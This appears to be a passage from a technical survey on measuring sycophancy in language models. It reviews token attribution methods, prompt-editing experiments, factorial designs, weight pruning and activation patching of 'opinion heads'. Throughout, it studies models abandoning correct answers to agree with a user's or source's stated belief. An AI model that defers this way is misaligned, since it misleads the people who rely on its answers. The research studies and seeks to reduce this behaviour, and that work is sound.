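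In the smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. This result only weakly supports the common practice of treating the five or ten highest-scoring tokens as the explanation.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in all three models, but in one of the smaller ones its lead depends on a single dataset. That dataset's yes/no questions produce values of about 2, meaning that masking some tokens changed the output more than zeroing the whole prompt did. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average falls from 0.919 to 0.550, behind raw attention at 0.567 and value zeroing at 0.568. Huang and Chan also used the same measures they report to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each dataset and model.

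Researchers usually test their own method, and such choices can easily favour it. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that their method beats nine others on the uncorrected soft measures. HETA multiplies an attention-based score by the sum of two terms, the curvature of the output around the token and the change in the output when the token is masked. A masking test suits HETA well because masking is part of its score. In one test with the model GPT-J, HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3 and the next best method has 2.05.

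The same table gives HETA a Soft-NS of 2.31 and some other methods negative values, although the formula above can only produce numbers between 0 and 1. Unless Pramanik and colleagues scaled the measure differently, these figures can't be right. The ranking of the older methods on this test also varies by model. Integrated gradients scores 1.87 and ContextCite 1.42 with GPT-J, but with Llama-3.1-70B integrated gradients scores 0.13 and ContextCite 1.17.

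### Planting a cue

A researcher can also write a prompt in which the relevant tokens are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated essay and ask for the password. When the model answers correctly, they compute the share of total attribution that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. This share, the hit ratio, should be close to 100%.

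Tests of seven existing methods, including gradient norms and gradient times input, mainly used Llama-2-7B. Even with short essays, more than half of the attribution went to irrelevant text. Hit ratios fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and past 2,000 several methods did nearly the same as giving every token the same score. Much of the misplaced attribution fell on words like "the" and "of" and on sentence boundaries.

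A method can rank tokens well and still have a low hit ratio. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 10 each and 3,900 irrelevant ones score 1 each. The ranking is perfect, but the hit ratio is 1,000/4,900, or about 20%. Small errors add up over a long text. This is a serious problem when summing scores over blocks, as the Authority Share Index does, but matters less when looking only for the top tokens. A high hit ratio can also mislead, because a method could reach 100% by assigning the whole score to the question and none to the password.

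The test also assumes that the essay has no effect on the answer, and Zhang and colleagues build this assumption into the hit ratio. It may be false, because attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so irrelevant text can influence an answer by drawing attention away from the password. Replacing parts of the essay and rerunning the model would test the assumption.

Pramanik and colleagues similarly place a passage from a story before a scientific passage that answers the question. They subtract the attribution on the story from the attribution on the words that support the answer, which GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked. Integrated gradients scores between −0.28 and −0.41 on the four models, so it puts more weight on the story than on the marked words. HETA scores between 4.25 and 5.10, but by the paper's definition the difference cannot exceed 1, because HETA's token scores are never negative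 and the measure scales them to sum to 1. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much better HETA is.

### Replacing one token at a time

The most direct way to test whether scores predict the effect of replacing a token is to replace individual tokens and check whether the scores rank them by effect. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) did this in *RIFT* with four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of their 576 test prompts contain records such as "river: M" among filler prose and ask which letter goes with a given key. The other 128 ask for one-word answers from Wikipedia paragraphs.

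In each prompt, the researchers picked 12 tokens and replaced each with a random token of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. For the record tasks, they measured the change in the margin between the answer's letter and a letter that no record contained. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They tested each token twice, with different replacements, and ranked the tokens by the average size of the change.

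The effects of the two replacements had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Replacing a token therefore has no single effect for a score to predict, and this limits how well any score can do. However, 0.71 is not the limit itself, because it compares one noisy measurement with another, and a score need not be noisy. If two replacements agree at $r$, Jin and colleagues estimate that a perfect score would correlate with their average at about

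$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}},$$

which is 0.86 to 0.91 here. They treat this as a rough guide, since the formula isn't strictly valid for rank correlations.

Jin and colleagues' own score, RIFT, reaches 0.52 to 0.68 against the average of two replacements. Against a single replacement it reaches 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the agreement between the two replacements. They finalized the code and the success criteria before computing any effects, so they could not tune the method to these prompts.

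RIFT uses only attention weights, averaged over the heads in each layer. It treats the model as a network of wires and finds the path of least resistance from a token to the position where the model answers. Staying at the same position for one layer adds a resistance between 1 and 2. Moving to another position adds 2 divided by the attention weight, so a weight of 0.5 adds 4 and a weight of 0.01 adds 200. The score is 1 divided by the path's total resistance. For the token containing the answer, this path nearly always contained a single jump, to the final position.

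Gradient times input reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the record tasks, where RIFT reached 0.52 to 0.63. This is the most direct evidence here on a gradient score, and it is discouraging. However, Jin and colleagues report it in one sentence and do not say whether they took absolute values. If they ranked tokens by signed scores, a token that strongly opposed the answer would come last even though replacing it had a large effect. They did not test integrated gradients.

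RIFT's success on the record tasks comes mostly from finding the right record. A rule that scores every token in the relevant records 1 and all others 0 would correlate with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70, better than RIFT does. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the effects there were small and noisy. RIFT's scores also have no sign, a drawback for studying sycophancy that gradient norms share. Their correlation with the signed effect of a replacement was 0.29 to 0.47.

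Shilpika and colleagues also tested their probabilistic score by replacing prompt tokens with plausible alternatives. The model repeated its original response less often when the replaced token had a large score. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a garbled reply to a prompt that began with "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. Changing the word to "Sentence" produced a coherent reply. But the score is itself an average over possible replacements, so this kind of test favors it. The study covers seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

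### Scores that mostly measure position

Jin and colleagues also tested two older ways of turning attention into token scores. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, which adds up the strength of every route from a token to the answer. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from the token to the answer.

Both methods favour early tokens, because information in these models only moves forwards and information from an early token has more positions to pass through. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the final position has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about $3\times10^{27}$. If all the links were equally strong, attention flow would give the distant token about 50 times the score of the near one, whatever the words were.

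Real attention weights are far from equal, but attention flow still favors early tokens. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. The bias was weaker in Llama, where the correlation between attention flow and closeness to the answer was −0.55 to −0.67. The actual effects of replacing tokens were almost unrelated to position. The table shows the average correlation between the scores and these effects for each task.

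| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Attention rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Follow a chain of two records | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall the first of two conflicting values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Attention flow would be particularly misleading for comparing an expert's biography with a question. In a Qwen3 model, it would probably rank the tokens of whichever came first higher, even if the order made no difference to the model. Other researchers have proposed versions that correct for position, but Jin and colleagues did not test them. The high first-token scores in the study by Nguyen and colleagues come from gradients, so the number of attention routes may not explain them.

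### Learning scores from deletions

ContextCite (2024) fits scores to the effects of deletions from the start, instead of testing them against deletions afterwards. It deletes random subsets of the sentences in a text and records how likely the model still is to give its original response. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as the sentences' scores. This takes at least 32 runs for each response.

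*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation with a method called AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. AT2 deletes random tokens from each of 2,000 training examples 32 times and finds the head weights that best predict the effects of these deletions. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

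Two tests compare AT2 with other attribution methods. The first deletes the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measures how far the response's log-probability falls. The second, the linear datamodeling score, deletes many random subsets of the text and checks whether the summed scores of the remaining parts correctly rank the resulting probabilities. On both tests, AT2 did better than gradient norms and plain averages of attention, and about as well as fitting a new linear model to many deletions for each response. The tasks were summarising, answering questions from a text, and tracing an answer to the model's written reasoning.

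AT2 should do well on these tests because they resemble its training task. To delete a token, Cohen-Wang and colleagues stop every attention head from reading it, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions. Such gaps don't ordinarily occur in a model's input, and scores that predict how they change the output may not predict the effect of rewording a sentence. In Zhang and colleagues' password test, AT2 spread substantial attribution over the irrelevant essay.

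A method with a high datamodeling score can also make large errors about single deletions. In the example of two experts, suppose we fit one linear model to the either-claim model's answers on the four possible prompts and another to the both-claims model's answers. Both fits give each claim a coefficient of 0.5, and their predictions have a high rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual outputs. But deleting one claim from the full prompt changes the answer only in the both-claims model.

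### Testing scores on stated beliefs

None of these tests uses prompts in which a user or an expert states a belief about the answer. How well the results apply to such prompts probably depends on the token. When a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and the model replies B, it may be copying the letter much as it copies M from "river: M", so the retrieval results give some reason to trust a score that marks the B as important.

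They give much less reason to trust the scores of "believe" or "Harvard". These words don't appear in the answer, so they can only influence it indirectly, for example by changing how much weight the model gives to the letter. The most similar task above is following a chain of two records, where the first matters only because it points to the second. Jin and colleagues had only 34 such prompts, and closeness to the answer alone did fairly well on them.

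A suitable test would start with questions the model answers correctly on the neutral prompt, then add a stated belief in a wrong option. It would include both the questions where the model keeps its correct answer and those where it switches to the stated one. The researcher would score every token for the answer margin, then replace the tokens one at a time with words a user might plausibly write, such as "suspect" for "believe", another university for "Harvard", or another wrong letter for "B". Trying several replacements for each token would show how much of the variation comes from the choice of replacement.

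The scores should predict both the direction and size of each change in the margin. They should do this even when comparing only tokens within the belief sentence. Otherwise a method could pass just by scoring the belief higher than the question, as the rule based on relevant records did. A demanding comparison would be a rule that gives all the credit to the asserted letter. If integrated gradients predicted the effects no better than this rule, its scores for the other words would not improve the predictions.

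Replacing one token at a time would still miss the effect of redundant tokens, so the test should also replace whole phrases and pairs of credentials. Repeating the test with the user's belief before the question and then after it would show whether the scores mostly measure position.

Replacing single tokens would take a modest amount of compute. With 285 questions of 95 tokens and four replacements for each token, it would require about 108,000 forward passes, less than a tenth of the number needed for the integrated gradients in the study by Nguyen and colleagues at 50 steps per answer.

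## What edited prompts show about stated beliefs

Most of the evidence on stated beliefs comes from experiments that measure replacement effects without attribution scores. Researchers hold the question and the asserted answer fixed, change one part of the wording, and compare the model's answers to the two prompts. With an open-weight model, they can subtract one answer margin from the other on each question and average the differences. Closed models often return only a letter, so researchers compare switch rates instead. A switch rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes to the asserted option, so it misses any shift in the margin that leaves the letter unchanged.

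Deleting "I believe the answer is (B)" removes an assertion, an answer letter and a first-person speaker all at once, and it shortens the prompt. Replacing the sentence with another of similar length lets us keep some of these and change the rest. What the difference in margin measures then depends on the replacement:

| Replacement for "I believe the answer is (B)" | What the difference in margin measures |
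|---|---|
| "I read this question on my way home" | a user asserting an answer, rather than just speaking |
| "I believe the answer is (C)" | the letter, with a belief in both prompts |
| "A friend believes the answer is (B)" | the user, rather than someone else, holding the belief |
| "I am certain the answer is (B)" | the degree of certainty |
| "I don't believe the answer is (B)" | asserting B, rather than mentioning it |

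### The user's expertise and a source's credibility

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave MMLU questions to seven models of similar size from seven families. Before each question they put an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option picked at random. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Agreement is a looser measure than the switch rate, but a model that guessed at random would agree only 25% of the time, so coincidence can't explain the result.

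In other prompts, users introduced themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced (for example, a professor of computer science). Their stated level hardly mattered, as agreement varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points within any model.

Shapira and colleagues found that models' answers depend heavily on the credentials of sources other than the user. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly on the neutral prompt. They then added a false claim naming the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible. They attributed the claim to the user, to a neutral third party ("I asked someone else, and they said the answer was…"), or to a credible source such as a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. The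 models changed their answers far more often when the claim was attributed to a credible source than when it was attributed to the user.

A lookup tool that the model called itself was among the most influential sources. A user's report of what the tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much, so most of the effect came from how the source was described rather than from whether the result arrived through a tool call or a user's message.

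"A standard textbook gives the answer as B" names a different source from "I believe the answer is B", but it also sounds more certain. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem in another test by changing only the stated accuracy of an independent source (20%, 50% or 90%). Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

We can work out how far such a number should move the margin. If a source is right with probability $p$ on four-option questions and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong letters, Bayes' rule says that hearing it name B should raise the margin of B over D by

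$$\log\frac{3p}{1-p}.$$

The margin should rise by 3.3 for a source that is right 90% of the time and by 1.1 for one that is right 50% of the time. It should fall by 0.3 for a source that is right 20% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. In the helium example, the neutral margin was −3, so only the 90% source should change the answer. The user's bare opinion raised that margin by 4.5, which would be appropriate if the user were right about 97% of the time.

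Real models can shift their answers further than this. In Llama-3.1-8B, when a user said only that they believed a wrong option, that option's log-odds against all the others rose by 5.6 on average. A shift that large would be justified if the user were right about 99% of the time. Reliable sources raised the log-odds by 6.5, although the prompts that state a source's accuracy give it as 90%. These figures suggest that Llama gives too much weight to both users and sources, though a few extreme answers can dominate an average of log-odds.

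The age and size of the models can't fully explain why the user's own expertise made so little difference, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both studies, and credible sources moved both of them more than a bare user belief did. The small difference may partly be because Wang and colleagues counted answer letters. In Llama, a reliable source added only 0.9 to the effect of a bare belief. A gain of that size changes the letter only where the belief has left the wrong option slightly behind the leading option, so a user's claim to be a professor could have a similar effect on the margin and barely change the agreement rate.

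Models may also discount what users claim about themselves. In most of the eight models Kumar and Chopra compared, a verified source had more effect than a user claiming to be an expert, which supports this. It isn't a general rule, though, since *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* found graded responses to expertise in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B. The obvious test would be to put "I am a professor, and I believe the answer is B" and "A professor says the answer is B" before the same questions and compare the margins, but nobody appears to have done this.

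A low attribution score on credentials in one prompt is therefore weak evidence about credentials in another. Nguyen and colleagues' claim share suggests that assertions matter more than biographies. But their experts are third parties, and Shapira and colleagues show by editing prompts that a third party's credibility can change the answer.

### Agreement without a wish to please

Integrated gradients could give "I believe the answer is (B)" a high score for any of several reasons. The model might be trying to please the user, treating the belief as evidence, however weak, or habitually repeating any answer that somebody endorses. The same false claim also moves models when it comes from a textbook, and trying to please the user wouldn't explain that effect.

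Shapira and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with prompts that contained two different wrong answers, one from the user and one from another source, such as a university professor. They repeated each prompt with the two answers swapped and varied which statement came first. When models changed their answer, they adopted the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A model that mainly tended to agree with the user would adopt the user's answer more often.

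The experiment also varied the system prompt, which told the model either that the user would receive its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

A model that ignored the instructions would produce the same result, so Shapira and colleagues checked that the models had understood them. In one check, the model also had to choose between two options, RELAY and SAFE. RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4 points, so the better choice depended on the audience. Other versions had payoffs that made SAFE the better choice for both audiences, to catch models that chose RELAY whenever the user was the audience.

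The result is weaker evidence against approval-seeking than it may seem. The prompts in both conditions stated that only factual correctness counted and that the user's approval would never affect the model's score or training, so a model that agrees with users to earn a reward had no reason to do so in either condition. The test also can't detect a habit. If training on human ratings taught a model to agree with users, it may keep agreeing when there is nobody to please.

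*BASIL* measures the user's effect more directly by changing who holds the belief. The model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is morally acceptable, in three versions of the prompt. The first contains no opinion, the second says that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, and the third says "I believe" instead. The change in log-odds from the first version to the second is the effect of somebody holding the belief, and the change from the second to the third is the extra effect of that person being the user.

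| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

(The two parts should add up to the total. They clearly don't for Phi-4, perhaps because the averages cover different items.)

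In the two small Llama models, nearly all of the effect depends on the user holding the belief. In GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the effect remains when the belief is a stranger's. The same high attribution score on a belief could therefore mean quite different things in different models. These results come from probabilities that the models stated in words for uncertain questions, and the split may differ for multiple-choice factual questions.

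The split also depends on the wording. When the prompts for Llama 3.2 3B said "is pretty sure" instead of "believes", the third party's part rose from −0.08 to 0.25 and the user's from 0.62 to 0.86. *BASIL* acknowledges that the third-party prompt may not be a clean control, because a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it. That would make the user's part look smaller than it is.

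Wang and colleagues likewise found more agreement with "I believe" than with "They believe", and Shapira and colleagues found more agreement with the user than with a neutral third party. So the user does have some extra influence. It is less clear whether this reflects a tendency to please the user, because someone who writes "a friend thought the answer was B" has passed on the friend's view without endorsing it, which is a reason to give it less weight.

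### Weights that serve deference and updating

Some models may defer less to users only because they revise their answers less for anyone. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models initially got wrong, and had the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. Across all the questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. An auditor who measured only agreement with the user would rate Opus 5 as better and miss the corrections it rejected.

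To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the model, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 prompts on which each model gave way to the user, and estimated how removing each weight $w$ would change the loss $\ell$, the negative log-probability of the sycophantic response:

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

This is gradient times input with a weight in place of an embedding (the sign reflects moving the weight towards zero). A positive value predicts that setting the weight to zero makes the response less likely. Shapira and colleagues protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero. They used the scores only to choose the weights and measured the effects by running the pruned model, a precaution that token scores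 also need.

In Llama, pruning reduced the share of answers that flipped under the user's influence from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices left the share at 57.4%. Pruning also worked on prompts unlike those used to select the weights. When the user challenged the model's answer in a follow-up message, the share of flips fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. No general benchmark score fell by more than four points in either model. Pruning did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback or the validation of users' moral views, so it doesn't address everything people call sycophancy.

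The pruned models also responded less to reliable sources, even though none of the prompts used to choose which weights to prune mentioned an external source. The table shows how much an assertion changed the log-odds of the asserted answer, before and after pruning.

| Model and claim | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong answer asserted | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
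| Llama, correct answer asserted | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| Qwen, wrong answer asserted | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Qwen, correct answer asserted | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning removed about half of the movement towards correct answers and 35% to 40% of the movement towards wrong ones. In Qwen, it reduced movement towards wrong answers more than movement towards correct ones.

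Shapira and colleagues then chose a second set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. It shared 30% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 39% in Llama. When they chose the sycophancy set again from different examples, it shared 70% of its weights with the original in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while a set chosen for recalling facts shared about 1%. The overlap is therefore far higher than unrelated tasks produce, but less than half of what we would expect if deferring to users and updating on sources used the same weights.

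Some of the overlap might come from the format, because the sycophancy prompts and the source prompts both contain multiple-choice questions and a claim about an option, while the recall questions have no options. Multiple-choice questions in which a letter appears for an unrelated reason would be a better control.

However, letter copying can't explain all the effects of these prompts. In some of them, the user says they doubt the correct option ("I don't think D is correct"). This lowered Llama's log-odds of the correct answer by 3.3, whereas a model that simply repeated the letter it had seen would have become more likely to choose D. The words around the letter evidently matter, and a high attribution score on the letter alone would not show that.

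### Certainty, commands and requests for reassurance

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, varied how the user puts an opinion. They wrote nudges at three levels of certainty, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", as statements, questions and commands. Each nudge has an opposite that pushes the other way, so the question and the style stay the same and only the direction changes. If $P_+$ is the share of prompts on which the model takes a chosen position after a nudge towards it, and $P_-$ the share after a nudge away from it, the score is

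$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P_+ + \tau}{P_- + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero.

The study tested six models on moral dilemmas, choices between two responses to a question, and contested yes/no questions, with 500 items of each kind. These tasks have no agreed correct answer, so the score measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's opinion, not whether they become wrong. Scores generally rose with certainty, and commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two responses, commands raised its score from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty, while scores for nudges phrased as questions stayed close to zero. However, a command is partly an instruction, so a model may follow it without adopting the opinion behind it.

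Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on the contested questions, where it tended to move away from opinions that users expressed with high certainty. Words like "I'm certain" can therefore have opposite effects in different models.

The size of these scores depends partly on $\tau$ and on which position we count. The highest, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is almost the largest value the formula allows. It implies that the model chose the position about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the same answers would score 1.97. A rise from 10% to 40% scores 0.60, but if we count the opposite position, the same answers go from 60% to 90% and score 0.18. Log-odds would change by 1.8 in both cases, which is a good reason to use them where the model's probabilities are available.

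A smaller edit adds a tag such as "right?" to a statement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests this on 106 models, and the effect depends heavily on the question format. In one format, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44 on the neutral wording and the tag lowered this by 43 points, while gpt-oss-120b fell by only 3 points from 92. In the two other formats, Opus 4.7 started at 4 and 1, and the tag changed its scores by −4 and +2. Scores that low can hardly fall, so they can't show whether the tag influenced the model less in those formats, though the margin between the two answers could.

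Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, studied personal situations, where sycophancy means affirming the user rather than switching a factual answer. They wrote a neutral version of each situation and seven others that add a cue, such as confidence, distress, a request for validation, or an instruction to judge independently. Across nine open-weight models, requests for validation and expressions of distress often increased affirmation. The instruction to judge independently and wording that presented the other side tended to reduce it.

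Huang and colleagues' sensitivity score is the share of all pairs of versions in which one reply is sycophantic and the other isn't. If only one of the eight versions changes the verdict, 7 of the 28 pairs differ and the score is 0.25. The maximum is 16 of 28, or 0.57, when the versions split evenly. A model that affirms the user only when the user is upset gets the same 0.25 as a model that always affirms the user except when told to judge independently. Interpreting the score therefore requires looking at the effects of the separate cues, which Huang and colleagues also report.

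### Running every combination

Changing one cue at a time shows its effect in only one setting. A credential may affect the answer when the user states a belief but have no effect when a cited textbook has already determined the answer. A factorial design tests every combination of cues, which takes eight prompts for three cues that are each either present or replaced by neutral text. The table gives invented margins for the helium question, where the three cues are a stated belief in B, a cited textbook that gives B, and a mention that the user teaches chemistry.

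| Claims in the prompt | Without the credential | With the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −3 |
| User's belief | 1.5 | 2 |
| Textbook | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Banzhaf value of a part, which statisticians call a main effect, is the average change in the margin when we add that part, over all combinations of the other parts. Adding the belief raises the margin by 4.5 with nothing else present, by 5 with the credential, and by 0.5 with the textbook, whether or not the credential is also present. Averaging these four changes gives the belief a Banzhaf value of 2.6. The same calculation gives 2.9 for the textbook and 0.1 for the credential.

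Shapley scores average the same changes but give more weight to adding a part first or last. With three parts, these two cases count for a third each, and the two in between count for a sixth each. The Shapley scores are 2.58, 2.83 and 0.08, and they add up to the total change of 5.5. The Banzhaf values add up to 5.625, so they can't be read as shares of the total, but each is the expected effect of adding that part if a coin toss decided whether each of the other parts was present.

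A Banzhaf value is an average, so it can hide the effect of removing a belief from a particular prompt. Here the average is 2.6, but removing the belief from the full prompt lowers the margin by only 0.5. Researchers should publish all eight margins next to the averages, since a factorial design already produces them.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied this design to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. In a typical prompt, a spinner stops at 10 or 65, and the model has to answer whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that number, then estimate the percentage. The prompt has four fields: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number. Six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, assigned probabilities to the answers from "0%" to "100%" for all 16 combinations of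 fields.

Higher numbers mostly raised the estimates. With the numbers 10 and 65, the typical difference was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment on people. The Banzhaf value of the number field often did not rise with the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher number usually raised the estimates but lowered the field's Banzhaf value. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that behaviour and attribution capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity.

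The choice of output may explain much of the disagreement. The study computes a Banzhaf value for the log-probability of each of the 101 answers and averages them. If the number 65 made high answers more likely and low answers less likely by the same amount, the effects would cancel in the average, even though the estimate would rise. The average mostly reflects whether the number makes a percentage of any size more likely to come next, just as an attribution of B's logit gives credit to "My answer is". For a stated belief, using the answer margin as the output avoids this problem.

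The other change is to fill in absent fields, which the anchoring study leaves empty. With only the number present, the prompt is "10. 10?", and without the number, the sentence about the spinner doesn't include where it stopped. Half of the combinations lack the final question. Since Banzhaf values weight all combinations equally, the model's reactions to such fragments count as much as its reactions to the real prompt. Replacing the missing parts with neutral sentences would keep all the prompts readable, and the question could stay in every prompt instead of being one of the parts that are removed.

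The number of prompts doubles with each part, so the design suits phrases and not tokens. Four parts on 285 questions take 4,560 runs, but ten parts would take about 292,000. Grammar also limits how small an edit can be. To attribute a belief to a friend instead of the user, we have to change "I believe" to "A friend believes". This alters the verb and adds a word, so no edit of this sentence isolates the token "I". If we try several replacements for each phrase, the spread of the results shows how much they depend on the choice of replacement.

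Even a complete set of combinations doesn't show how a model used the words. Two models could have the same margins on all eight prompts in the table even if one copies the letter B from the user's sentence and the other uses the sentence as evidence against helium and then searches for an alternative. Telling them apart requires measurements inside the models, for example of the attention heads that carry the opinion to the final position.

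## How a stated belief reaches the answer inside the model

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If editing a prompt shows that "I believe the answer is (B)" changed the answer, patching can show at which layer this happened and which parts of the model were involved.

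At every token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and of a feed-forward network to this list. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so an opinion stated in the prompt can affect the answer only if heads move it to the last position, where the model computes the logits.

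For the helium question, patching takes three runs:

1. Run the neutral prompt and save one internal state, such as the output of a single head at the last position. The model answers D.
2. Run the biased prompt and record the answer margin. The model answers B.
3. Run the biased prompt again, but overwrite that one state with the saved one and let the model compute the rest as usual.

The normalised logit difference is the share of the opinion's effect that the patch undoes:

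$$R = \frac{m_{\text{biased}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{biased}} - m_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch restores none of the original answer's lead, and 1 means it restores all of it. In the helium example, the margin is −3 on the neutral prompt and 1.5 on the biased one. If a patch lowers it to 0.6, then $R = 0.9/4.5 = 0.2$, and the model still answers B. The model returns to its original answer once $R$ exceeds a third. $R$ is negative if the patch pushes the margin further towards B.

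A model that copies the letter B would probably depend on different internal states than one that uses the opinion to reconsider the options. But patching the last position doesn't show which words a state came from, because the neutral prompt leaves out the whole sentence stating the opinion.

### Separating the opinion from the letter

Chen and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it on MMLU questions from 15 scientific, medical and engineering subjects. They ended each prompt with the unfinished reply "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token would be a letter.

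When an opinion changes the answer from D to B, some internal states differ because of the opinion and others only because the model is about to output a different letter. To separate them, Chen and colleagues added a prompt without an opinion that swaps the labels of helium and hydrogen but leaves their texts in place. The model now answers B because helium has become option B. States that matter in this comparison help produce the letter, so a state that matters only in the comparison with the biased prompt is more likely to carry the opinion. The Authority Share Index has no such control, so it may partly reflect which letter the model chose.

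They first patched the entire residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Llama's layers run from 0 to 31. When they patched into the label-swapped run, recovery was almost zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. When they patched into the biased run, recovery began rising around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved an answer there.

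A simpler tool, the logit lens, misses this early stage. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get each letter's probability. At layer 16 of the neutral run, the correct letter had a probability of 23% among the four, close to chance. The opinion was already affecting the outcome, but the last position didn't yet contain a readable preference for any letter.

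Chen and colleagues then patched each head's output separately and found two groups of heads. In the later layers, a head's effect in the biased run correlated strongly with its effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.85), so these heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. In the earlier layers, the correlation was weak (r = 0.26), and a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only when the prompt included an opinion.

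They also ablated the opinion heads by setting their output to zero. The table shows the results for all three models. Every answer to the biased prompts was sycophantic before patching, because the researchers selected the questions that way.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of answer retrieval | 17 of 0–31 | 18 of 0–31 | 28 of 0–41 |
| Sycophantic answers left after patching the top opinion heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
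| Largest gain in accuracy on biased prompts from ablating one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss in accuracy on neutral prompts from ablating one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

Ablating a small set of heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on neutral prompts nearly unchanged. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in the other two models. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything a head does, not just the part that the opinion changed. The accuracy figures come only from questions the model had answered correctly, so they don't show whether ablation harms other abilities.

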